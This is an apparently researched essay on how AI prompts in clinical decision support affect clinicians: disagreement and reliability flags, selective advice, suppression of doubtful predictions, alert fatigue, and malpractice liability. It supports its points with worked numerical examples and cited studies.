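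A system can choose which cases to flag by comparing the AI's diagnosis with the clinician's. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* reports a test of one model, ConfiDx, on 200 hospital cases in which medical experts had made 162 correct diagnoses and 38 wrong ones. ConfiDx disagreed with 28 of the wrong diagnoses and 14 of the right ones. Flagging these 42 disagreements would therefore have caught 74% of the experts' errors, and two thirds of the flags would have been correct. This would be a good basis for disagreement prompts, but help from ConfiDx did not substantially improve the experts' diagnostic accuracy. A disagreement shows that at least one of the two diagnoses is wrong, but the clinician still has to work out which.

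In the other 10 errors, ConfiDx agreed with the expert. A clinician and an AI are more likely to make the same error when they rely on the same information. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people fail to allow for this overlap. He suggested training AI systems to focus on information the human isn't already using.

### Likely errors and costly errors

Case-risk alerts and reliability flags select different patients because case-risk alerts depend on how much harm an error would do, while reliability flags depend on how likely an error is. Expected harm is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. In the invented cases below, harm is measured in arbitrary points.

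| Patient | Probability that the AI's advice is wrong | Cost of an uncorrected error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen calf after surgery | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Chest pain with a typical heart-attack tracing | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| Itchy rash | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Sore throat | 3% | 5 | 0.15 |

If the clinician has time to double-check the advice for only one patient, a case-risk alert would select the patient with chest pain because a mistake there would do the most harm, even though the advice is almost certainly right. A reliability flag would select the patient with the rash because that advice is the most likely to be wrong, even though a mistake would do little harm. Expected harm is greatest for the patient with the swollen calf, who ranks second for both the severity and the probability of a mistake.

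Expected harm can also be used to set thresholds. A check is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time and tests it requires and the delay to other patients. Suppose that burden is equivalent to one point of harm, and the check corrects half of the errors it looks for. For an error that causes 200 points of harm, the check is worthwhile when the probability of error is above 1%, because half of 1% of 200 is one point. For an error that causes 10 points, the probability has to be above 20%. A single threshold for all diagnoses would therefore produce too many flags for rashes or too few for clots.

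The share of errors that a check can correct matters as much as the other two numbers. If the clinic has no scanner and an examination can't distinguish a clot from an infection, flagging the swollen calf is useful only if the clinician can refer the patient elsewhere. Hospitals will rarely know any of these quantities precisely, and people will disagree about how many errors about rashes are as bad as one about a clot. But a hospital that uses one threshold for everything is also making a judgment, because it treats all errors as equally serious.

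### When a flag catches more errors than it hides

Even if a flag is accurate, clinicians may treat its absence as a sign that the advice is safe and check unflagged cases less. The following invented example shows how good a flag must be to make up for this reduced checking.

An AI system gives advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. A flag marks 70 of the 100 errors and 90 of the 900 correct outputs. Of the 160 flagged cases, 70 (44%) are errors.

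Without flags, clinicians catch 30 of the 100 errors. With flags, they look harder at the marked cases and catch 60% of the 70 errors there, or 42. They relax on the rest and catch only 15% of the 30 errors there, or 4.5 on average. The total rises from 30 to 46.5.

To find the break-even point, let *s* be the share of the AI's errors that the flag marks. The share that clinicians catch is then:

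0.60 × *s* + 0.15 × (1 − *s*) = 0.15 + 0.45 × *s*

If *s* is the share of errors that are flagged, clinicians catch 0.15 + 0.45 × *s* of all errors. Flags help only if this is more than the 0.30 that clinicians caught without them, so *s* must be greater than one third. Below that, clinicians catch fewer errors than they would with no flags, because the extra unflagged errors they miss outnumber the extra flagged errors they catch. If the software flagged 160 cases at random, it would flag about 16 of the 100 errors, and clinicians would catch about 22 errors instead of 30.

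Whether flagging helps depends heavily on how much less carefully clinicians check unflagged cases. If they continued to catch 30% of the unflagged errors, any flag that marked some errors would increase the number caught. If they caught only 5% of them, the flag would have to mark more than 45% of all errors to avoid reducing the number caught. A developer can measure *s* on old records, but only a study of clinicians can measure how they treat unflagged cases.

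The calculation so far assumes that false flags do no harm, so the 44% positive predictive value doesn't affect it. In practice, false flags take time, may contribute to alert fatigue, and can create errors. If clinicians wrongly overturn 10% of the 90 correct outputs that the flag marked, they add 9 errors, and the net figure falls from 46.5 to 37.5. The flag still helps, but the gain over 30 shrinks from 16.5 errors to 7.5. With those 9 added errors, the flag needs to mark more than 53% of the AI's errors to break even. If clinicians overturned more than about 18% of the correct outputs that were flagged, the gain would disappear.

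Counting errors also ignores how harmful each one is. Suppose that, without flags, clinicians caught 30% of the errors in both groups, so 21 of the 70 and 9 of the 30. With flags, they correct 21 more of the marked errors and 4.5 fewer of the unmarked ones. Before subtracting any new errors, flags reduce total harm unless the unmarked errors are on average more than 4.7 times as harmful as the marked ones. A reliability flag that is good at finding doubtful rashes but poor at finding missed clots could therefore increase total harm.

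### Learning when to advise

A system can also give advice only in selected cases. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained software to offer advice only when it was likely to improve on the human's first answer. This criterion differs from the AI's probability of error because even a mediocre recommendation is worth showing to someone who has made a worse judgment, and a good one adds nothing if the person is already right.

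Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 online workers rather than clinicians. Each worker estimated the risk that each of 50 real criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. The researchers knew whether each defendant had done so. Workers first made their own estimate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Depending on their group, they might then see an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

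To determine when to give advice, the researchers trained a second model on 6,250 estimates that 250 other people had made without help. The algorithm had been more accurate than the person in about a third of these cases. The second model used the description of the defendant, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate to identify such cases. In the experiment, it gave advice on 37% of cases and was right about whether to advise 74.1% of the time.

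Noti and Chen compared this group with four others. One got no advice, one always got it, and one got it at random. In the last group, the software used the defendants' real outcomes to give advice only when the algorithm was more accurate, which no working system could do. The main accuracy score was 1 minus the squared gap between the final estimate and the outcome. An estimate of 70% for a defendant who broke the terms scored 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

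| Advice | Accuracy score | Advice adopted exactly when it differed | False alarms among defendants who complied | Misses among defendants who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the software expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| When it was known to be better | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

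Participants did better with selective advice than with constant advice, though the difference in the main score was small. The last group's higher score shows that better selection could add much more. Participants did worse with advice at random times than with constant advice, so the benefit of selective advice came from choosing the right moments and not merely from giving less advice.

The random group also adopted advice more than twice as often as the constant-advice group. Within the random group, participants who happened to receive less advice were more likely to follow it, which Noti and Chen call the scarcity effect. They suspect that people get used to constant advice, but their design could not separate this from other explanations for the large gap between groups. Following advice more often did not guarantee better decisions, since the random group still scored lower than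 the constant-advice group.

The last column of the table suggests a risk for hospitals. With selective advice, participants raised far fewer false alarms, but they classified 51.4% of the defendants who broke the terms as low-risk, compared with 41.8% under constant advice. In medicine, that could mean fewer unnecessary scans but more missed clots. The software learned from examples that recorded only whether the algorithm was more accurate, so it did not treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. A medical version could give misses more weight during training.

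Another benefit of selective advice was that participants kept predicting zero risk for some defendants. Participants without advice gave 10.5% of defendants a risk of zero, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never predicted zero, and participants who saw its estimate every time learned to copy it and almost stopped predicting zero themselves. With selective advice, participants still predicted zero 11.0% of the time.

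A clinical version would need a large record of clinicians' unaided judgments and of what later happened to their patients. Like a disagreement prompt, it would also need clinicians to enter a diagnosis before they saw any advice.

### "Look here" and "do this"

When software identifies an important case, it can either prompt the clinician to look carefully or recommend a decision. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call the first an attention signal and the second an action signal. Their 2025 working paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, compared the two in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries and no clinicians. The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles.

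The participants played full games. In some, the software showed them the best move at critical moments (an action signal). In others, it marked the same kind of moment as critical but suggested no move (an attention signal). In the rest, it gave no help. Players did better with either signal than with no help. Action signals produced better moves at the marked moments, but players made more mistakes and took longer over the unaided moves that followed. Attention signals produced a smaller immediate gain but better play afterwards.

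Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one player as saying, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Working out a move involves thinking about the likely replies, so a player who copies a move has to start again on the next turn.

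Some of the "uncharted waters" effect may come from unsuitable advice rather than laziness. A chess engine's best move can lead to a position that only an engine would play well. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tested this idea by using models of human play to recommend the move with the best prospects given how the player was likely to continue. When the software could intervene only a limited number of times, these recommendations did better than the engine's best moves, particularly for players of low and middling skill. The result lends the unsuitable-advice explanation some support, though the study assumed that players followed every recommendation exactly. A medical recommendation could fail in the same way if it started a treatment that the clinic couldn't monitor.

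Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit they got from action signals. Weaker players gained less and often needed more explicit help. Howard found that weaker players manage their attention worse, so they have more to gain from knowing where to look, but they are also less able to find the right move once they know. Clinicians may resemble expert players within their own specialty and weaker players outside it. A dermatologist could make good use of "look again at this mole", while a general practitioner might need to know which feature looked suspicious.

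Attention signals in chess are more like case-risk alerts than reliability flags, because they mark moments when a mistake would be serious. The chess software was also extremely accurate, so a player who saw a signal could trust that the position deserved extra time. In the invented example above, more than half of the flags were false. The experiment therefore supports "look here" messages under unusually good conditions. It also shows that designers should measure later decisions as well as the flagged one, particularly in medicine, where one diagnosis leads to a series of further choices.

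### Hiding doubtful predictions

A flag leaves doubtful advice on the screen, where it can still mislead. The alternative is to hide the advice, which researchers call suppression or selective prediction. If the system had withheld its suggestion of cellulitis, the clinician would have had only her own diagnosis of a clot to act on. But when a suppressed prediction is correct, the clinician loses a chance to fix an error.

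Brown and colleagues tested suppression in a simulation that used clinicians' decisions from real records, but no clinician responded to the AI. One task used the urgency scores that staff gave patients on arrival, from 60,361 records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and 393,576 at a Boston hospital. The other used decisions about whether to send patients home, and its model predicted whether they would return within 30 days.

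The researchers then applied rules for how simulated clinicians would react to a prediction. The clinicians changed their decision only when the AI rated the patient as sicker than they had. They always accepted such a prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For everyone else, they accepted it 20% of the time.

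The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column covers three versions of the auditor.

| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with every prediction | Clinicians with doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Urgency, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
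| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

When the AI was better than the clinicians, as in the urgency task, hiding some of its predictions lost most of the benefit. When the AI was worse, hiding predictions prevented most or all of the damage, but so would switching the AI off. Hiding predictions beat both showing them all and switching the AI off only in the Vanderbilt discharge task, where the best version improved on clinicians alone by 0.009. The discharge results also call for caution because a decision to send a patient home is not a forecast of whether the patient will return.

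An auditor can also be too strict. The researchers tested the auditors with an artificial model that gave the right answer 95% of the time. In three of the four tests, one auditor left the clinicians' score the same as without AI, as if it had hidden every useful prediction. In the Vanderbilt urgency task, the score was 0.772 with this auditor and 0.941 with every prediction shown. The artificial model's errors were random, so the auditor had no pattern to learn.

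Suppression could also be unfair. If a model performs poorly for one group of patients, an auditor may hide most of its predictions for that group, leaving their clinicians with little help. Brown and colleagues compared error rates by race, age and gender and found that, with the realistic model, suppression was often fairer than showing every prediction. They did not test a model deliberately biased against one group.

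The simulation leaves out what clinicians infer when the software is silent, which determined the outcome in the invented example. The simulated clinicians kept their original decision whenever a prediction was missing. Real ones might conclude that the patient was safe, or trust the remaining predictions more because someone had filtered them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, in an experiment with wildlife-conservation data, that people's accuracy depended on whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew that the system had deferred to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians and found that withholding predictions offset some of the harm from inaccurate AI, but that clinicians missed more true cases when they knew the AI had abstained.

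## The case against adding prompts

Clinicians already see many prompts on their screens. At the Institute for Family Health, a network of clinics in and around New York City, a typical primary-care clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug warnings a year between 2010 and 2013. The arguments for reminders and flags focus on the case in which a message appears. Critics object that each message takes attention from the others, encourages decisions that protect the clinician more than the patient, and exposes clinicians to blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

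### Clinicians already dismiss most alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the New York records, covering 112 clinicians and more than 430,000 visits. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders, by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug interaction and allergy warnings.

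Other hospitals and clinics have reported similar figures. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. The lowest rate, about 60%, comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Those practices had screened the alerts to minimize unimportant ones.

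Overriding an alert can be appropriate. At the Saudi hospital, the two most common reasons physicians gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%), so many said they would follow the advice in the alert they overrode. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides in the Harvard-affiliated practices appropriate, even though the sample came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most often. For the kidney alerts, however, they judged only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate. Across the 23 studies in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

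Poor alerts explain some of this variation. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers examined 382 alerts and considered only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the figure applies to a hospital's worst alerts. A clinician who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about most but would have missed the 28 relevant ones.

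Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too little time and attention to separate useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitization, in which an alert becomes less effective as people get used to it. Overload requires fewer alerts, while changing how an alert looks could reduce desensitization.

The results mostly supported overload as the explanation. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, on average, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders for signs of desensitization and found no steady decline in acceptance. That test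 was small, and they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

A 30% drop in the acceptance rate can cancel the benefit of an extra reminder. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowered the acceptance rate to 14%, the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit. The clinician would read and dismiss more reminders without acting on any more of them. If the new reminder was less important than the ones it displaced, patients would be worse off.

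This calculation assumes the association is causal, which the study can't establish. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, and those clinicians may have differed in other ways. After statistical adjustment, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which fits poorly with the overload explanation. An earlier systematic review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

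Most of this evidence concerns older warnings about drugs and routine care, not messages about AI advice. It is probably more worrying for responsibility reminders than for flags, because a flag contains something new about the case, while a line such as "You are responsible for this diagnosis" is the same for every patient. If clinicians stop reading because of repetition, a reminder at every sign-off is unlikely to keep their attention.

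### The work that an alert creates

Alerts take little time when clinicians ignore them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites figures from a large academic health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month for hospital inpatients. Clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on them, or just under five seconds per alert. Five seconds is enough time to close a pop-up, but not to look up a kidney test and reconsider a dose. At two minutes per alert, the total would have been about 1,770 hours a month.

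An effective prompt therefore creates much more work for clinicians than a useless one. Kalgi Modi of Johns Hopkins University calls this extra effort "verification work". In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) explains that a clinician whose patient is labelled "high risk" may have to check the data behind the label, acknowledge the alert, and record whether they agree, even if they had already reached a clear view of the patient. The clinician's assessment may take no longer than before, but documenting it for the software takes extra time. Several AI tools from different vendors can make this worse by producing overlapping alerts or conflicting advice.

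Modi's article is an argument and contains no new data. It cites a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. More accurate alerts may therefore fail to reduce fatigue if they also become more frequent. AI systems can update a patient's risk estimate continuously, so they have more occasions to raise an alert than older systems did.

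However, some alerts save work. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood results were back, because doctors spend so much time keeping track of them. The same participant dismissed an alert about resuscitation status that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they hadn't opened it to update that status. Others reported little fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Few complaints about a prompt could therefore mean that clinicians find it useful or that they no longer notice it.

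### Can hospitals remove the bad alerts?

Supporters of alerts reply that hospitals should choose them better. This is easier because a few alerts often cause much of the problem. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined 3.7 million interruptive alerts that one institution recorded in the first half of 2023. Eleven of its 1,500 alert types accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest 74.9% of the time. Correcting a few alerts could therefore remove many interruptions, although the remaining alerts also had a high override rate.

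AI can help find faults in alerts. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model on two years of records to predict when users would dismiss a particular alert. They converted the patterns it had learned into rules that a person could read. According to one rule, users were less likely to accept a breast-cancer screening alert for a patient in hospice care. An obvious improvement is to stop showing the alert for such patients.

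The method produced 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 matched changes that the hospital's staff later made by hand, and clinicians identified another 20 in interviews as consistent with best practice. The researchers calculated that these 96 changes would have eliminated 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. They did not test how the changes would affect patients. The reduction is worthwhile, but more than 90% of the alerts would remain.

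The method learns from the alerts clinicians dismiss, and they sometimes dismiss good ones. Reviewers judged about 70% of the sampled overrides of the kidney alerts inappropriate. A model trained on those decisions could recommend removing warnings that prescribers should have followed. Clinical review of each suggestion guards against this but makes the process slower and more expensive.

Showing flags only in selected cases can be worthwhile if the software finds enough of the errors to make up for reduced checking in the other cases. Targeting is less useful for responsibility reminders. A hospital could show the reminder only when the clinician and the AI disagree, as Liu and Wu did in one group of their vignette study, but that is also when a clinician is most likely to worry about the consequences of rejecting the advice.

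### When disagreeing has a cost of its own

A clinician may respond too strongly to an alert even when they understand it perfectly. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain how. In the model, a recommendation changes what people believe, as in most accounts of AI advice, but it also makes an error feel worse, or have worse consequences, when they made it against the advice.

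McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why departing from a recommendation carries this extra penalty. An institution may audit people who do so, or criticise them if the decision goes badly. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they may measure losses against the recommended action.

The swollen calf shows how the model works. The clinician must decide whether to send the patient for a scan. Let *S* be the harm from an unnecessary scan, *M* the harm from a missed clot, and *p* the probability of a clot, given everything the clinician knows, including the alert. Skipping the scan has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Ordering it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *S*. The clinician should order the scan when

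*p* > *S* / (*S* + *M*)

If an unnecessary scan costs 1 point and a missed clot costs 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Now suppose a high-risk alert appeared, and missing a clot after it would cost the clinician an additional *D* points in criticism, worry or legal trouble. The clinician's personal threshold becomes

*S* / (*S* + *M* + *D*)

If *D* is 30, the threshold falls to 1/50, or 2%. A clinician who correctly puts the probability at 3% will now order the scan. Among 100 such patients, scanning everyone causes 97 points of harm from 97 unnecessary scans, while scanning nobody causes 57 points from three missed clots. Scanning is worse for the patients as a group but better for the clinician, who would face 147 points if the three missed clots were discovered after an alert.

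Conversely, if software labels a patient low-risk, the clinician may fear criticism for ordering a scan that turns out to be unnecessary. An extra penalty of just 1 point for that error would raise the threshold from 5% to about 9.5%. Some patients who should have a scan would then go without one. In both cases, the clinician gives less weight to what only the clinician knows, such as how the leg feels or what the patient said about the pain.

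If the model is right, the wording of a responsibility reminder also matters. If a reminder made every error feel twice as serious, *S* and *M* would both double and the threshold would stay at 5%. The clinician might think harder, but wouldn't need more or less evidence to order a scan. A reminder that brought only missed diagnoses to mind would lower the threshold. One that made the clinician more afraid of contradicting the AI would increase deference to both good and bad advice. Johnson suspected a similar effect in people under high stakes.

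As one remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess propose issuing a recommendation less often if people see a downside to ignoring it. Another is to have the software display "don't know", or withhold its risk score, when its prediction is least certain. This removes the added downside of disagreeing in borderline cases, where the clinician's own information is most valuable. But it has the same drawbacks as hiding doubtful predictions.

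The model shows what follows if *D* exists, but it doesn't estimate how large *D* is in a hospital. It also assumes that, without *D*, the clinician would weigh the two errors in the patient's best interests. If busy clinicians tend to order too few scans because each one delays their other patients, some fear of ignoring an alert could bring their decisions closer to the right threshold.

### How a risk score changes what people care about

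An alert could also shift decisions without any threat of punishment, by drawing attention to one danger and away from other considerations. Green and Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), with 2,140 online participants in the United States. Some decided whether to detain criminal defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than risk, since detention takes away a defendant's liberty and refusing a loan may deny help to a low-income family.

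Green and Chen divided each decision into estimating a risk, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and then weighing that risk against other considerations. If a risk score improves only the estimate, two people who perceive the same risk should be equally likely to refuse the loan, whether or not they saw a score. If those who saw the score refuse more often at the same perceived risk, the score has changed how much the risk matters to them.

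In both settings, the scores made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how they weighed risk when making decisions. In the loan task, participants who saw scores were more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. These shifts counteracted the potential benefits of better predictions.

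Earlier experiments had similar results but did not separate the two steps. Green and Chen describe one in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. The judges might have cared more about risk, or they might only have revised their estimates of it.

Green and Chen's participants were laypeople who faced no audit or lawsuit, so fear of blame is unlikely to explain their caution. The results therefore support a different mechanism from the one in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, and both could affect clinicians. Clinicians may not react as strongly, since they have training and see the patient, but medicine involves comparable trade-offs. For example, a case-risk alert about infection gives no information about the harm from an unnecessary antibiotic.

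In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, the physician Dr Patel recalls colleagues starting antibiotics because an alert had suggested infection, although the clinical picture did not clearly support it. Patel also describes pressure to justify doing nothing once an alert has appeared. Dr Brodkin replies in the same article that unaided doctors fix on their first impressions and overlook deteriorating patients, which an alert can help to correct. Both are describing their own experience, and neither counts the patients whom alerts helped or harmed. They disagree partly about whether doctors do too little or too much without alerts, which determines whether a push towards action is useful or harmful.

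A design that shows information without recommending a decision might reduce the pressure. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, tested several designs in simulated consultations, in which British clinicians advised actors playing patients on starting insulin or having a caesarean section. The clinicians generally preferred a design that displayed facts, such as the risk of a ruptured womb, without a recommendation, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as an unspoken recommendation to test, so leaving out explicit recommendations may not remove the pressure.

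Hospitals can also directly reduce the burden of rejecting AI advice. Modi reports that some clinicians feel they have to explain more when they reject AI guidance than when they follow it. A hospital could review accepted advice as closely as overrides, and ask for a reason in both cases or in neither. Supporters value a required reason for every override as a form of accountability, but requiring reasons only for overrides would also make agreeing with the AI easier than overriding it.

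### Responsibility without control

The last objection is about fairness as well as behaviour. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a clinician who approves an AI system's recommendation may absorb the legal liability for its errors, while the people who designed, bought and installed the system escape it. They compare the clinician to a heat sink, the metal part that draws heat away from a computer chip.

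The argument against adding prompts begins with what the clinician can and can't control. Suppose an AI system recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept or reject the recommendation, but may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The recommendation may also lead the clinician to doubt a sound judgment. Guidance from NHS England nevertheless requires a health professional to make the final decision and says the professional may be legally accountable for it.

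Reminding clinicians that they are responsible gives them no facts about the system's training data, no time to investigate and no power to change the software. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car, who must take over immediately when asked. They report that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. Reminding those drivers that they were responsible would not have given them time to brake.

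English law makes it easier to sue the clinician than the software company. A patient who sues over a defective product has to identify and prove the defect, which is difficult and expensive with an opaque AI system. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician requires less evidence. The employer usually pays any compensation under vicarious liability, but the court must first find that the clinician was at fault. As *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out, a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally even when someone else pays. Suing clinicians also leaves software companies with little incentive to make their products more reliable than profitability requires.

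These arguments concern how existing law would apply, and Lawton and colleagues do not base them on a series of decided AI cases. They are also specific to one legal system. The European Union has reformed its product-liability rules, partly to deal with software, but the reforms don't apply in the United Kingdom.

Clinicians do expect to be blamed. In the simulated consultations, several answered "Me" when interviewers asked who would be liable for harm. In the interviews in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians worried about being sued for failing to act, or for acting too slowly, after software had marked a patient as at risk of suicide. One imagined being off sick for a few days while the record showed the risk and nobody responded. This is good evidence of what clinicians fear, though not of how harshly courts would treat them. In McLaughlin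 and Spiess's model, the fear alone is enough to create the extra cost.

### Would a recorded alert count against a clinician?

Researchers have begun to study this question by asking members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an early version with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated it in the United States and extended it to Germany. Because independent, court-appointed medical experts strongly influence the outcome of German cases, the second study included 248 German physicians as well as laypeople from both countries.

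Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her physician chose a chemotherapy dose. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same choice.

When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American participants gave physicians who accepted it an average rating of 5.45 and those who rejected it 4.74. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended a nonstandard dose, ratings were similar whether the physician had accepted or rejected it. Following the AI's advice therefore offered some protection when the advice matched ordinary practice. But a physician who rejected a standard dose went against both the AI and the usual treatment, so these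 ratings don't show how much of the difference came from ignoring the AI.

An experiment involving a missed brain bleed more closely resembles a case with a recorded alert. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the brain-bleed case didn't mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, half did. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, nearly three-quarters did.

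The radiologist made the same error in each version, so the difference of about 25 points between the last two conditions reflects what the AI had found. In the model, *D* represents this kind of extra cost. Participants blamed the radiologist less when they had information about the AI's mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to one-third after participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

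The order of work may also matter. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, first without the AI and then again with it.

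After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two readings. The gap of nearly 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though with samples of this size the true difference could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 points.

We can't tell from the experiment which part of the double reading mattered. Participants may have been impressed that the radiologist looked twice, or that the radiologist formed the first opinion without the AI. A version with both readings after the AI's result would have helped separate these explanations. The radiologist was wrong both times, so the second reading improved the legal defence without helping the patient.

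According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study appeared in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026. AJMC (2026) notes that the study's results may not generalise or predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

None of these experiments tested an on-screen prompt of the kinds considered here. The table separates the nearest evidence from what remains conjecture.

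| What the record contains | Nearest evidence | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A case-risk alert that the clinician dismissed and that proved right | More participants blamed the radiologist when the AI had found the missed bleed | A general "high risk" label might count for less than a specific finding |
| A reliability flag on advice that the clinician rejected | Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate | A warning about one case might help the clinician in the same way |
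| A reliability flag on wrong advice that the clinician followed | None | The flag might increase blame, because the clinician had a warning |
| The clinician's own diagnosis, entered before the AI's advice | Fewer participants found a breach after two readings, the first without AI | A quick provisional diagnosis might be less convincing than a full reading |
| A signed responsibility reminder | None | A lawyer might use the signature to show that the clinician knew the duty, but the duty exists without it |

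The first row gives hospitals a reason to be careful with case-risk alerts. When the danger is rare, most of these alerts are false, so clinicians have to dismiss many of them. Each dismissal leaves a record that will look bad if that patient comes to harm. A jury would see that one alert and might never learn about the hundreds of false ones before it. The results for error rates suggest that telling jurors about the false alerts could help the clinician, if the court allows it.

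For responsibility reminders, the usual reply is that the law makes clinicians responsible with or without a reminder, so removing it would only leave them perhaps less aware of their responsibility. Lawton and colleagues cite a survey by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, in which only 30% of clinicians clearly understood who was responsible when a decision based on AI was wrong. A reminder could inform some of the other 70%.

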